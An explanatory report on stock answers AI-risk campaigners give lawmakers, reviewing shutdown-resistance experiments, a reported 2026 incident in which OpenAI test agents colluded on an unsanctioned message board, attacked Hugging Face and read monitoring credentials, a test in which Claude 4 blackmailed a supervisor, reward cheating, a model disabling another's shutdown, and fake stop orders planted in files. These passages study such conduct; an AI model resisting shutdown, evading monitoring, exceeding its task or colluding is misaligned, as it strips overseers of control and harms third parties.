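# Prepared answers to lawmakers' objections about AI risk

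## What objections do lawmakers raise, and who prepares the answers?

A stock rebuttal is a short reply, written in advance, to a common objection. Campaigners who brief lawmakers on the dangers of advanced AI rely on them because they hear the same objections in meeting after meeting, such as "just turn it off", "it's just autocomplete" and "China will build it anyway". These campaigners are most concerned about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. They expect it to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task.

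In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the briefers' material is based on this statement. Hundreds of researchers and industry figures signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Briefers now bring the list of signatories to meetings, and several common objections are to the list itself.

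### The meeting

The most detailed account of these meetings is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez (2025), policy adviser at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. It describes briefings of about 45 minutes with members of the UK Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez judged that 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had used ChatGPT for a simple job, such as help with a speech, and little else. One staffer thought it was "only good for chicken recipes".

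A member of the House of Commons typically employs three to five people, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff at all. Hardly anyone in these offices has time to read about AI. A prepared answer has to make sense to someone with no background in the subject, and the lawmaker has to be able to repeat it to a constituent or a journalist. It also has to be right, since nobody in the office is likely to check it.

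*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a dialogue in which hath interviews Orpheus, who held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June 2023 while working at CAIS. Orpheus had half expected ridicule about science fiction, but the staffers were curious. They asked what a large language model was (an AI system first trained to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks), how to regulate AI without stifling innovation, and how to do so without losing to China.

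Both accounts come from advocates describing their own meetings, and both advocates warn that people in these offices are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time. The advocates could record only what lawmakers and staff were willing to say aloud.

### The objections

Some objections are about the technology itself. A lawmaker may think that someone can always switch an AI system off, that a language model only completes text, or that engineers could just program AI to be safe. A related objection is that AI is a tool like any other. Campaigners answer that companies are now building agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps to complete a task, with little human direction.

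People who raise political objections accept the danger, or at least set it aside, but doubt the remedy. They argue that China will not cooperate, that regulation stifles innovation, that nobody can stop progress, or that other problems are more immediate. García Martínez also heard a defeatist version from people who pointed out that governments had failed even to get videos of suicides off the internet, and asked how governments were supposed to manage something as powerful as AI.

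Lawmakers also doubt the messengers. They object that the warning sounds like science fiction, that the experts disagree, and that the company heads are hyping their product. These objections follow from the way a briefing opens. García Martínez starts with the CAIS signatories because a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the standing to assert extinction risk alone. This is an appeal to authority, which relies on who is worried rather than why, so it invites questions about the authorities.

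Neither García Martínez nor Orpheus reports how many times each objection came up. The nearest figures are from 2023 and concern the American public. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why, then sorted the explanations of the 31.2% who disagreed. The shares below come from its *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The pairing with stock objections is approximate, and one person could give several reasons.

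| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Nearest stock objection |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "More immediate problems" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | None: a flat denial |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "More immediate problems" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "Just turn it off", "just program it safe" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "Regulation stifles innovation" |
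| AI is not capable of harm | 5.0% | "It's just a tool", "it's just autocomplete" |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | "Sounds like science fiction" |

The largest group, those with other priorities, made up only about 11% of everyone who took part. The well-known technical objections were rare. One respondent asked why nobody could just shut the computer off, but fewer than one doubter in ten argued that humans would stay in control, while more than a third thought other matters came first. China is not among the themes, probably because the question was about priorities rather than a law. Orpheus's staffers, who had regulation in mind, raised China themselves. The "not yet" answers are the most outdated, since these respondents were judging the AI of 2023. One of them complained that Siri could not take dictation reliably.

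Lawmakers also have other worries about AI, which compete with extinction risk for their attention. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 congressional roundtable where one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness.

### Who writes the answers

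The people who write answers to these objections have had quite different readers in mind, and only some were thinking of lawmakers.

AISafety.info is a website that Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started under the name Stampy. Its intended readers range from complete newcomers to people who want to become researchers. The team announced the site's 2023 trial opening in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The site then had 280 answers online and hundreds more in draft. A question may come from the monthly threads where AISafety.info invited beginners to ask anything, however basic. Volunteers and paid editors draft the answer in a shared document. The published page links to that document, where any reader can leave a comment for the editors to address.

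At AISafety.info, review consists of editing by people close to the project. In its funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the team named Miles as quality control manager and planned more contact with outside experts. The team also said its answers could do harm if they convinced a reader that AI will be very powerful but not that it is hard to make safe. A lawmaker who drew that conclusion would have a reason to want AI built faster.

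A briefer has to adapt AISafety.info's entries before using them with lawmakers. According to the page *What is this site about?*, the site's writers want to inform readers rather than promote any particular policy, so the entries don't include an ask, the specific action that an advocate requests from a lawmaker at the end of a meeting. The entries are also too long to recite in conversation. *Why can't we just turn the AI off*, for example, includes footnotes and further reading.

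Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* preserves a copy of the site from 20 March 2026, when it was online with a chatbot beside the articles. The project is short of money. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the AISafety.info team wrote that the project was "about to die". Spending had fallen from about $12,000 a month to $6,000, and donors had given $395 towards a goal of $40,000. The team, which called itself a "skeleton crew", will struggle to keep some 300 articles current.

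PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, wrote its *FAQ* for the general public, including potential protesters. The *FAQ* mixes objections such as "what about China?" with questions about funding and membership. Several answers are dated. In one, PauseAI assures readers that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is not going to kill them. In another, it cites the SAT, an American college admission test that AI passed in April 2023, as a sign of how fast AI is advancing.

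*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) is a set of materials for meetings with lawmakers' offices in Washington. It was last updated in April 2026 and was made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI. It includes a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for the briefer's own use. The sheet divides half an hour into two minutes for thanks, five for who is worried, seven for key ideas, eight for solutions, and eight for questions and requests. The requests are for a classified briefing on AI risks, a ban on superintelligence under national security powers, and an international treaty.

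Because eight minutes is not long, the sheet answers each of its eleven "pushbacks" with a "core response" of a few short sentences. In five cases, an arrow leads to an analogy or a historical precedent. Oddly, the eleven don't include "just turn it off" or "it's just autocomplete". The closest entries are "just program it safe" and "it's just a tool".

The sheet answers the objection that "regulation stifles innovation" by saying that only the most powerful systems would face rules, and that safety standards made people willing to take medicines and board aeroplanes. García Martínez sets out the reasoning behind such answers as a formal argument: AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors, those sectors must meet strict safety standards, and therefore AI should too. An opponent can deny the comparison or hold that the existing standards are already excessive. The example of medicines will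 not reassure someone who thinks drug regulators delay useful medicines, so the briefer needs another answer for that person.

The reply to the objection that there are "more immediate problems" begins with companies' forecasts of human-level AI within two to three years, followed by the point that rules take years to negotiate. The order should be reversed, because a lawmaker who distrusts the companies can dismiss their forecasts, but the need to prepare early remains even if human-level AI takes longer. Rethink Priorities drew a similar lesson from its survey.

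### A worked example: "experts disagree"

One entry on the sheet is wrong. If a lawmaker objects that experts disagree, the briefer is supposed to reply that they disagree about how risky AI is (10–50%) and how soon (2–10 years), but not about whether there is a risk. The entry also includes the line "Even the floor is 10%", with an arrow to the analogy that nobody boards an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing.

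Many AI researchers put the existential risk from AI below 10%. For the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

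The lawmaker's objection is correct. A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less, which is below the supposed floor. The mean is 16.2%, about three times as high, because some respondents gave much larger numbers. If the lower half averaged between 0 and 5%, the upper half must have averaged roughly 27 to 32%.

Experts also disagree about "whether". AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* makes much the same case as the cheat sheet, but acknowledges that Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, both leading AI scientists, dismiss the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The estimates it collects also suggest where the sheet's range came from. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, has said 20%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey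 Hinton has said more than 50%, but lowers this to 10 to 20% because others disagree. A range of 10–50% fits the views of these famous and worried people fairly well, but not those of AI researchers in general.

Torres's material drew on resources from PauseAI, which gives the right figure: a median of 5% and a mean of around 14% for AI researchers. PauseAI also warns that people who choose to work in AI may be inclined to expect good from it. It writes that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive and that it might take months or decades, a much wider range than the sheet's 2–10 years.

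The survey is three years old, and Kestin and Soares think it plausible that opinion has moved since as AI improved. Their own survey cannot settle the matter. It covered 89 people at a talk that Soares gave on the danger of superintelligence, and only ten of them called themselves experts. A briefer should look for a newer survey of researchers before using the number, and should give the year in any case. A corrected answer might run:

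> "Experts disagree widely about the danger. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance that AI wipes us out or permanently disempowers us at 5% or less. The average was 16%, because some put it far higher. Yann LeCun dismisses the danger, while Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance at 10 to 20%. I can't tell you who is right, but 5% is one chance in twenty, and I think that is enough to want safety rules."

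The correction barely weakens the argument, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing either. But sceptics can fairly object to the analogy on two other grounds, whatever number is used. An aircraft engineer's failure rate rests on tests and past crashes, while a researcher's 5% is a judgment about something that has never happened. A passenger also loses little by staying on the ground, whereas forgoing advanced AI would mean forgoing its benefits.

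Other mistakes on the sheet seem to be accidents of copying and shortening. The sheet attributes its meeting advice to "140+ congressional briefings", a phrase that Torres's web page repeats, but the briefings took place in the United Kingdom. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. A congressional aide who hears the wrong version will think that other congressional offices have had the same briefing. García Martínez also quotes Amodei guessing on a podcast that "maybe" people now understand 3% of how AI systems work. The sheet shortens this to "Creators understand ~3%", leaving out the "maybe".

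### Using an answer in the room

A parliamentarian once told ControlAI that if a company were developing a system with unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. García Martínez advises responding to a remark like this by asking whether boards always prevent harm, and says most people quickly see that they do not. Asking matters because a vague "that won't happen" can rest on quite different beliefs. One person trusts company boards, while another assumes that a system would have to be conscious or evil before it could scheme against anyone. Even an accurate answer about boards would not address the second person's objection.

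Many objections are partly true, and García Martínez grants the true part, calling the suspicion of hype "a fair concern". The reply to the complaint about social media is "exactly", because governments acted too late and nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so rules need to come before it. This argument works for systems that do not exist yet, but less well for the chatbots that lawmakers already have on their phones. A briefer who is asked about those should acknowledge that it is too late for early rules.

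As part of the same approach, García Martínez recommends telling a lawmaker "this isn't my area of expertise" when that is so, and being open about how certain each claim is. The reason is that people try to influence parliamentarians all day and nearly all of them sound confident, so parliamentarians can learn little from confidence. Orpheus also wanted to know whether a would-be briefer could recognise the limits of their knowledge and hedge accordingly.

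García Martínez expected to have to treat Conservative and Labour members differently, but found that party mattered less than background, such as a degree in computer science, earlier work on environmental agreements, or a child with a job in technology. The advice is to keep one message for all parties, since a lawmaker who discovers that the message changes with the audience will stop trusting the briefer. Deciding what to emphasize is harder. Orpheus never hid the possibility that humans could lose control of AI, but listed it among other dangers and seldom made it the main point. Orpheus later thought it had deserved more weight.

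New answers go first to staffers, who ask more questions than the lawmakers they work for and are frank about what they have not understood. García Martínez keeps about 80% of a pitch fixed and experiments with the rest, taking care not to overreact to early comments. Staffers and MPs had all predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians later did. García Martínez learned from this to ask how many people gave a piece of feedback, and to require a great deal of it before changing a core message. That rule is sensible for wording and emphasis but not for facts. If even one staffer points out that the floor is not 10%, the sheet should be reprinted.

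## What are sound answers to "just turn it off" and "it's just autocomplete"?

### "Just turn it off"

A lawmaker who says "just turn it off" is describing what engineers already do, and a briefer should concede at once that people can normally shut down today's AI systems. Companies start and stop them all day. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had broken into its own network and another company's. It stopped the test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

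The usual short answer to "just turn it off" is about future systems. In AISafety.info's version, an AI might want to avoid being switched off and, if it were capable enough, would succeed. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and appears in full in Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Suppose a machine's objective is to fetch coffee. If someone switches it off on the way, no coffee arrives. A machine that understands this has a reason to disable its off switch, even though it does not fear death and nobody gave it the goal of surviving. The same goes for curing cancer or almost any other objective.

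The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned this idea into a theorem. Thorstad (2026) sets it out and criticises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose someone will press an agent's shutdown button with probability *g*, and the agent can lower that probability to *f* by interfering. Let *P* be what the agent expects after a press and *U* what it expects otherwise. Interfering replaces the gamble *gP* + (1 − *g*)*U* with *fP* + (1 − *f*)*U*. An agent that prefers *U* to *P* will interfere, because the second gamble gives it a better chance of *U*.

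The proof assumes that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Without that assumption, the conclusion does not follow, because an agent with a strong enough aversion to tampering will leave the button alone. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. Conitzer proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, as a failsafe.

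The coffee example shows that a goal-directed system has a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that it will act on that reason. Developers can try to train the system to have a stronger reason to comply. But training might produce a system that complies in every test and then behaves differently in a situation nobody tested.

### What the experiments found

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether existing models act like the coffee machine. As Thorstad describes it, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get a new problem. Partway through, a notice warned that the next use of the command would start a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4,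 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

Those models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 fell to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a handout for congressional offices, claims that OpenAI's most capable model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 tests "even when explicitly told to allow shutdown". This conflicts with the 0% and 2% above. The 79 appears to come from runs without that instruction, so briefers should not repeat the claim.

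In reply, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the models had received conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that makes finishing impossible. The researchers rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything but immediate compliance as failure. Gemini complied in 7% of runs at first, and in 84% when the prompt told it in advance to accept a shutdown. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the prompt also made clear that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply. It still complied when told that a newer model would replace it.

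This is good evidence against a survival instinct, but the coffee argument does not depend on one. When Gemini failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task or save its progress, which is the same reason the coffee machine has in that argument. In these tests, Gemini complied every time the order was clear. One commenter objected that developers cannot write a clear order against every kind of misbehaviour in advance, and Google DeepMind did not claim that its wording would work everywhere.

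*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models. The researchers replayed recorded work sessions, inserted a request to stop, and let the agent check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Across 63,000 trials, agents failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. Some agents kept working even after confirming the signature. The table gives results for the set with the highest failure rates.

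| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Obeyed a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

For the last column, the researchers hid a fake stop order in files that the agents read as they worked. The agents were supposed to ignore it. Gemini nearly always obeyed real stop orders, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. Anyone who can slip a file to such an agent can stop it, so a dependable off switch needs a way to verify who sent the order.

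The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks with a shortcut that was usually forbidden, such as disabling shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a November 2026 audit by Concordia AI, a Beijing firm, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of the relevant tests when it had no added guardrails. The auditors stressed that these were scripted tests, not live use.

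None of these experiments produced a system that people could not switch off. Biyani and colleagues, for instance, measured whether an agent obeyed a message, not whether it could keep running if an operator ended the program from outside. For today's models, the experiments don't support the suggestion in *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion piece, that real AI may be even harder to shut down than HAL, the rogue computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

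### Noticing in time

An off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. The best evidence on this is the July 2026 incident, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs. METR evaluates AI systems independently, and its team spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scoring worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment.

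Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the group. That would be strange in a system with a survival instinct, but it makes sense in one that pursues a goal. METR cautions that it had to use often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and that its data missed a small part of the activity.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene, and shutting the agents down seems to have been easier than deciding to do it. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation need not stop. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted its tests. Agents had a new board running by 8 July. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13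 July, but OpenAI began stopping runs only on 19 July, after another alert. By then agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters, and according to Axios they had also read credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool.

Copies are a second obstacle to turning an AI off. A briefer can use the example of DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of V4 Pro (the numbers that make up the model) and cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. AISafety.info gives a less ordinary example, in which an AI copies itself across the internet. Other AI systems might also interfere with a shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after positive interactions with that model.

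The last obstacle is dependence. Conitzer points out that people may be tempted to keep a system running because they benefit from it. A minister would hesitate to switch off a system that paid pensions, even if she had good reason to distrust it.

### Asking for an off switch

An advocate who tells a lawmaker that nobody can switch AI off will then have trouble asking for the power to do so. The UK amendment NC12 illustrates this problem. Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled it on 18 March 2026, with drafting input from ControlAI, according to lgonza and a co-writer, whose group works with ControlAI.

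Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication channels and hold regular exercises.

NC12 never came to a vote in the House of Commons. When MPs finished with the Bill on 16 June 2026, they voted on three other amendments and rejected them all, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. The Bill then passed its third reading. NC12 addressed a real gap. According to written evidence published by UK Parliament, the Bill had no adequate framework for safely shutting down compromised AI systems.

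The duties in NC12 suggest a wording that removes the contradiction:

> "We can switch off today's systems if someone notices in time. We have to build that ability into data centres, practise using it, and make sure we still have it as the systems improve."

With this wording, advocates promise less than some of them would like. NC12's powers would have applied only once a minister had reasonable grounds to believe there was an emergency, so someone would still have had to notice it. And if a superintelligence could evade any shutdown, a shutdown power would not protect against it. Advocates who fear that would need to ask for something else, such as a ban on building superintelligence.

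### "It's just autocomplete"

A language model does write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learned to do this from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down. A sceptic can therefore argue that a model that resists shutdown is continuing a familiar story. This would explain why, in a test that Thorstad recounts, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails and then blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their tasks with the possibility of role-play in mind.

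The usual answer to "it's just autocomplete" is that predicting text well takes more than knowing phrases. In the first stage of training, the model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average penalty.

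A model completing the sentence "The train left at 14:10 and took 95 minutes, so it arrived at" can predict from grammar that a time comes next. But if it has never seen the sentence, it has to do the sum to give 15:45 a high probability. Training favours any internal process that improves the prediction, including arithmetic, so the task of predicting text does not limit what a model can learn. Shallow associations are enough to predict a great deal of text, though, so only evidence can show whether a particular model has learned more than those.

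Claude 3.5 Haiku produces one word at a time, but Anthropic found in 2025 that it can work towards a word chosen in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues looked inside the model as it wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, the word "rabbit" was already active as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

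The autocomplete comparison leaves out later training, in which developers give the model tasks and reward success, so it learns what works and not just what people would write. It can also learn to cheat. OpenAI found that an agent told to recreate a program had exploited a flaw to copy the original, and had received a high reward for it. The strongest evidence of capability is a proof made with AI that settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859, so no model could have copied the proof from its training text.

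A system can prove theorems without threatening anyone. The danger depends not only on what the system can do, but also on what goals it pursues, what people let it control, and whether they can stop it. Many briefers show only that AI is capable and leave out these other factors.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, builds the best sceptical case on this distinction. It argues that capability is not the same as power. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, and a system would have to prove reliable in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. Meanwhile, people can keep control with familiar tools such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

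The Hugging Face incident weakens one part of this case, because OpenAI's agents did their damage in testing, before anyone had decided to trust them with anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards and has since promised stronger isolation and monitoring, which is how other industries respond to accidents. That reply is good as long as each accident is small enough to learn from. Advocates fear an accident too large for that, and July's incident cannot settle whether they are right. Lawmakers who side with Narayanan and Kapoor still have reason to want off switches that work.

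Briefers also answer "autocomplete" with slogans about how little anyone understands these systems. One of these, "grown, not built", shortens Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", which Dario Amodei quotes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Olah's wording is better because engineers do choose a model's design, data and rewards, even though they do not write its internal rules. OpenAI traced some of its agents' misbehaviour to their rewards.

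The claim that "creators understand about 3%" comes from a guess Amodei made on a podcast, and nobody has said what 100% would mean. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) gives a more useful account. Explaining a model's workings completely has proved difficult, so Anthropic's team now concentrates on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. A briefer can fairly say that developers can read parts of what happens inside a model but cannot yet explain all of it.

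A sound short answer would be:

> "It does work by predicting text, but that's a poor guide to what it can do. AI has just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether it's dangerous is a separate question, which depends on what it's trying to do and whether we can stop it."

### "Just turn it off" at three lengths

In one sentence:

> "We can turn today's AI off if someone notices the problem in time, and we need rules to make sure that stays true."

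In one minute:

> "You're right, and companies switch these systems off every day. The hard part is knowing when to do it. This July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks, but it didn't start stopping the runs until six days after the attack ended. Switching systems off may also get harder. A system that has been given a job has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it can't finish. Today's models usually stop when they get a clear order, though not always. Nobody knows whether much more capable ones will. So I'd like data centres to have shutdown equipment that works, and to practise using it, before we need it."

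As a paragraph to leave behind:

> "Operators can normally shut down today's AI systems, but they may not notice a problem in time. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face (METR, August 2026). OpenAI had seen warning signs since May and began stopping the test runs on 19 July, six days after the attack ended (OpenAI, August 2026). In an October 2026 study of seven models, agents that could verify a shutdown request failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6% of trials, depending on the tasks (Biyani and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*). The study tested obedience, and it does not show that AI is impossible to switch off. We ask that the law require large data centres to install shutdown equipment, secure the channel for shutdown orders, and hold regular exercises, as amendment NC12 proposed in the UK in March 2026."

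## What is a sound answer to "China will build it anyway"?

"China will build it anyway" is several claims in one sentence. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, writes out the logic that people often give him. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The objection usually draws on four beliefs:

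1. China is trying to build superintelligence.
2. China would continue whatever other countries did.
3. Getting there first would protect the winner.
4. Safety rules would cost the United States or its allies their lead.

A lawmaker who says "China will build it anyway" may have only one of several concerns in mind, so a briefer should first ask which one. A speech on treaties won't address a worry about compliance costs.

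Most of them came up at a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). Representative Ritchie Torres predicted that "the first country to reach ASI" (artificial superintelligence) would probably be the superpower of the century. Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether getting safety right might lose the race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw no trade-off, because airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. Johnson wanted to believe this, but he put the question again to Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" and said he suspected that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about the risks. Clark's answer was weak because it dealt with sales when Johnson had asked about speed.

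### Is China trying, and would it stop?

Chinese companies talk about superintelligence more than their government does. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Beijing's main AI plan is about spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI at a human level. The government has also not centralised the country's computing power, which a state-led push would require. But Alibaba's chief executive has presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. A briefer can say that Beijing has not publicly made superintelligence a national goal, but should not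 claim that China isn't trying to build it, because some of its companies are.

Mahnken's suspicion was already wrong in 2025. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a Chinese safety framework from September 2024, which warned that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". On 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that apply throughout a system's life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in AI's abilities, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment,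 called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

These statements show that Chinese officials worry about losing control, and the promised laws weaken the fear that only Western companies will face rules. They don't show that China would slow down. The *Qiushi* essay doesn't call for that, as jacquesthibs points out, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as policy. Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, writes Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

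Diplomacy hasn't settled the question either. In September the two governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 20 November Donald Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But the day before, Euronews had published *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A sceptic can answer that the country that is behind gives up little by making such appeals. That may be so, but nobody can know whether Beijing would refuse a verified limit until Washington offers one.

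### Would winning protect the winner?

Advocates usually reply that no country wins a race to build a system that nobody controls. As Bengio writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, "We all lose." This reply works only if the listener already accepts that superintelligence could escape control. To a listener who doesn't, talk of enormous power is a reason to hurry. Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, and concluded, "We have got to win."

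Even a lawmaker who accepts the danger can want to race. If China will build superintelligence regardless, the danger remains despite American restraint, and the most dangerous work falls to developers whom Americans can't inspect. Clark told the committee, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The military stakes are also high. thezvi's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* mentions drone swarms, decisive cyber weapons and the possible end of nuclear deterrence, and a country that came second might not get another chance.

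Hawks also have specific reasons for distrust. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in one year. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) described how developers use fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. Three US security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September 2026 (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). If the Chinese government can't or won't stop smuggling and distillation, a hawk may ask, why would it keep a treaty whose violations are harder to detect?

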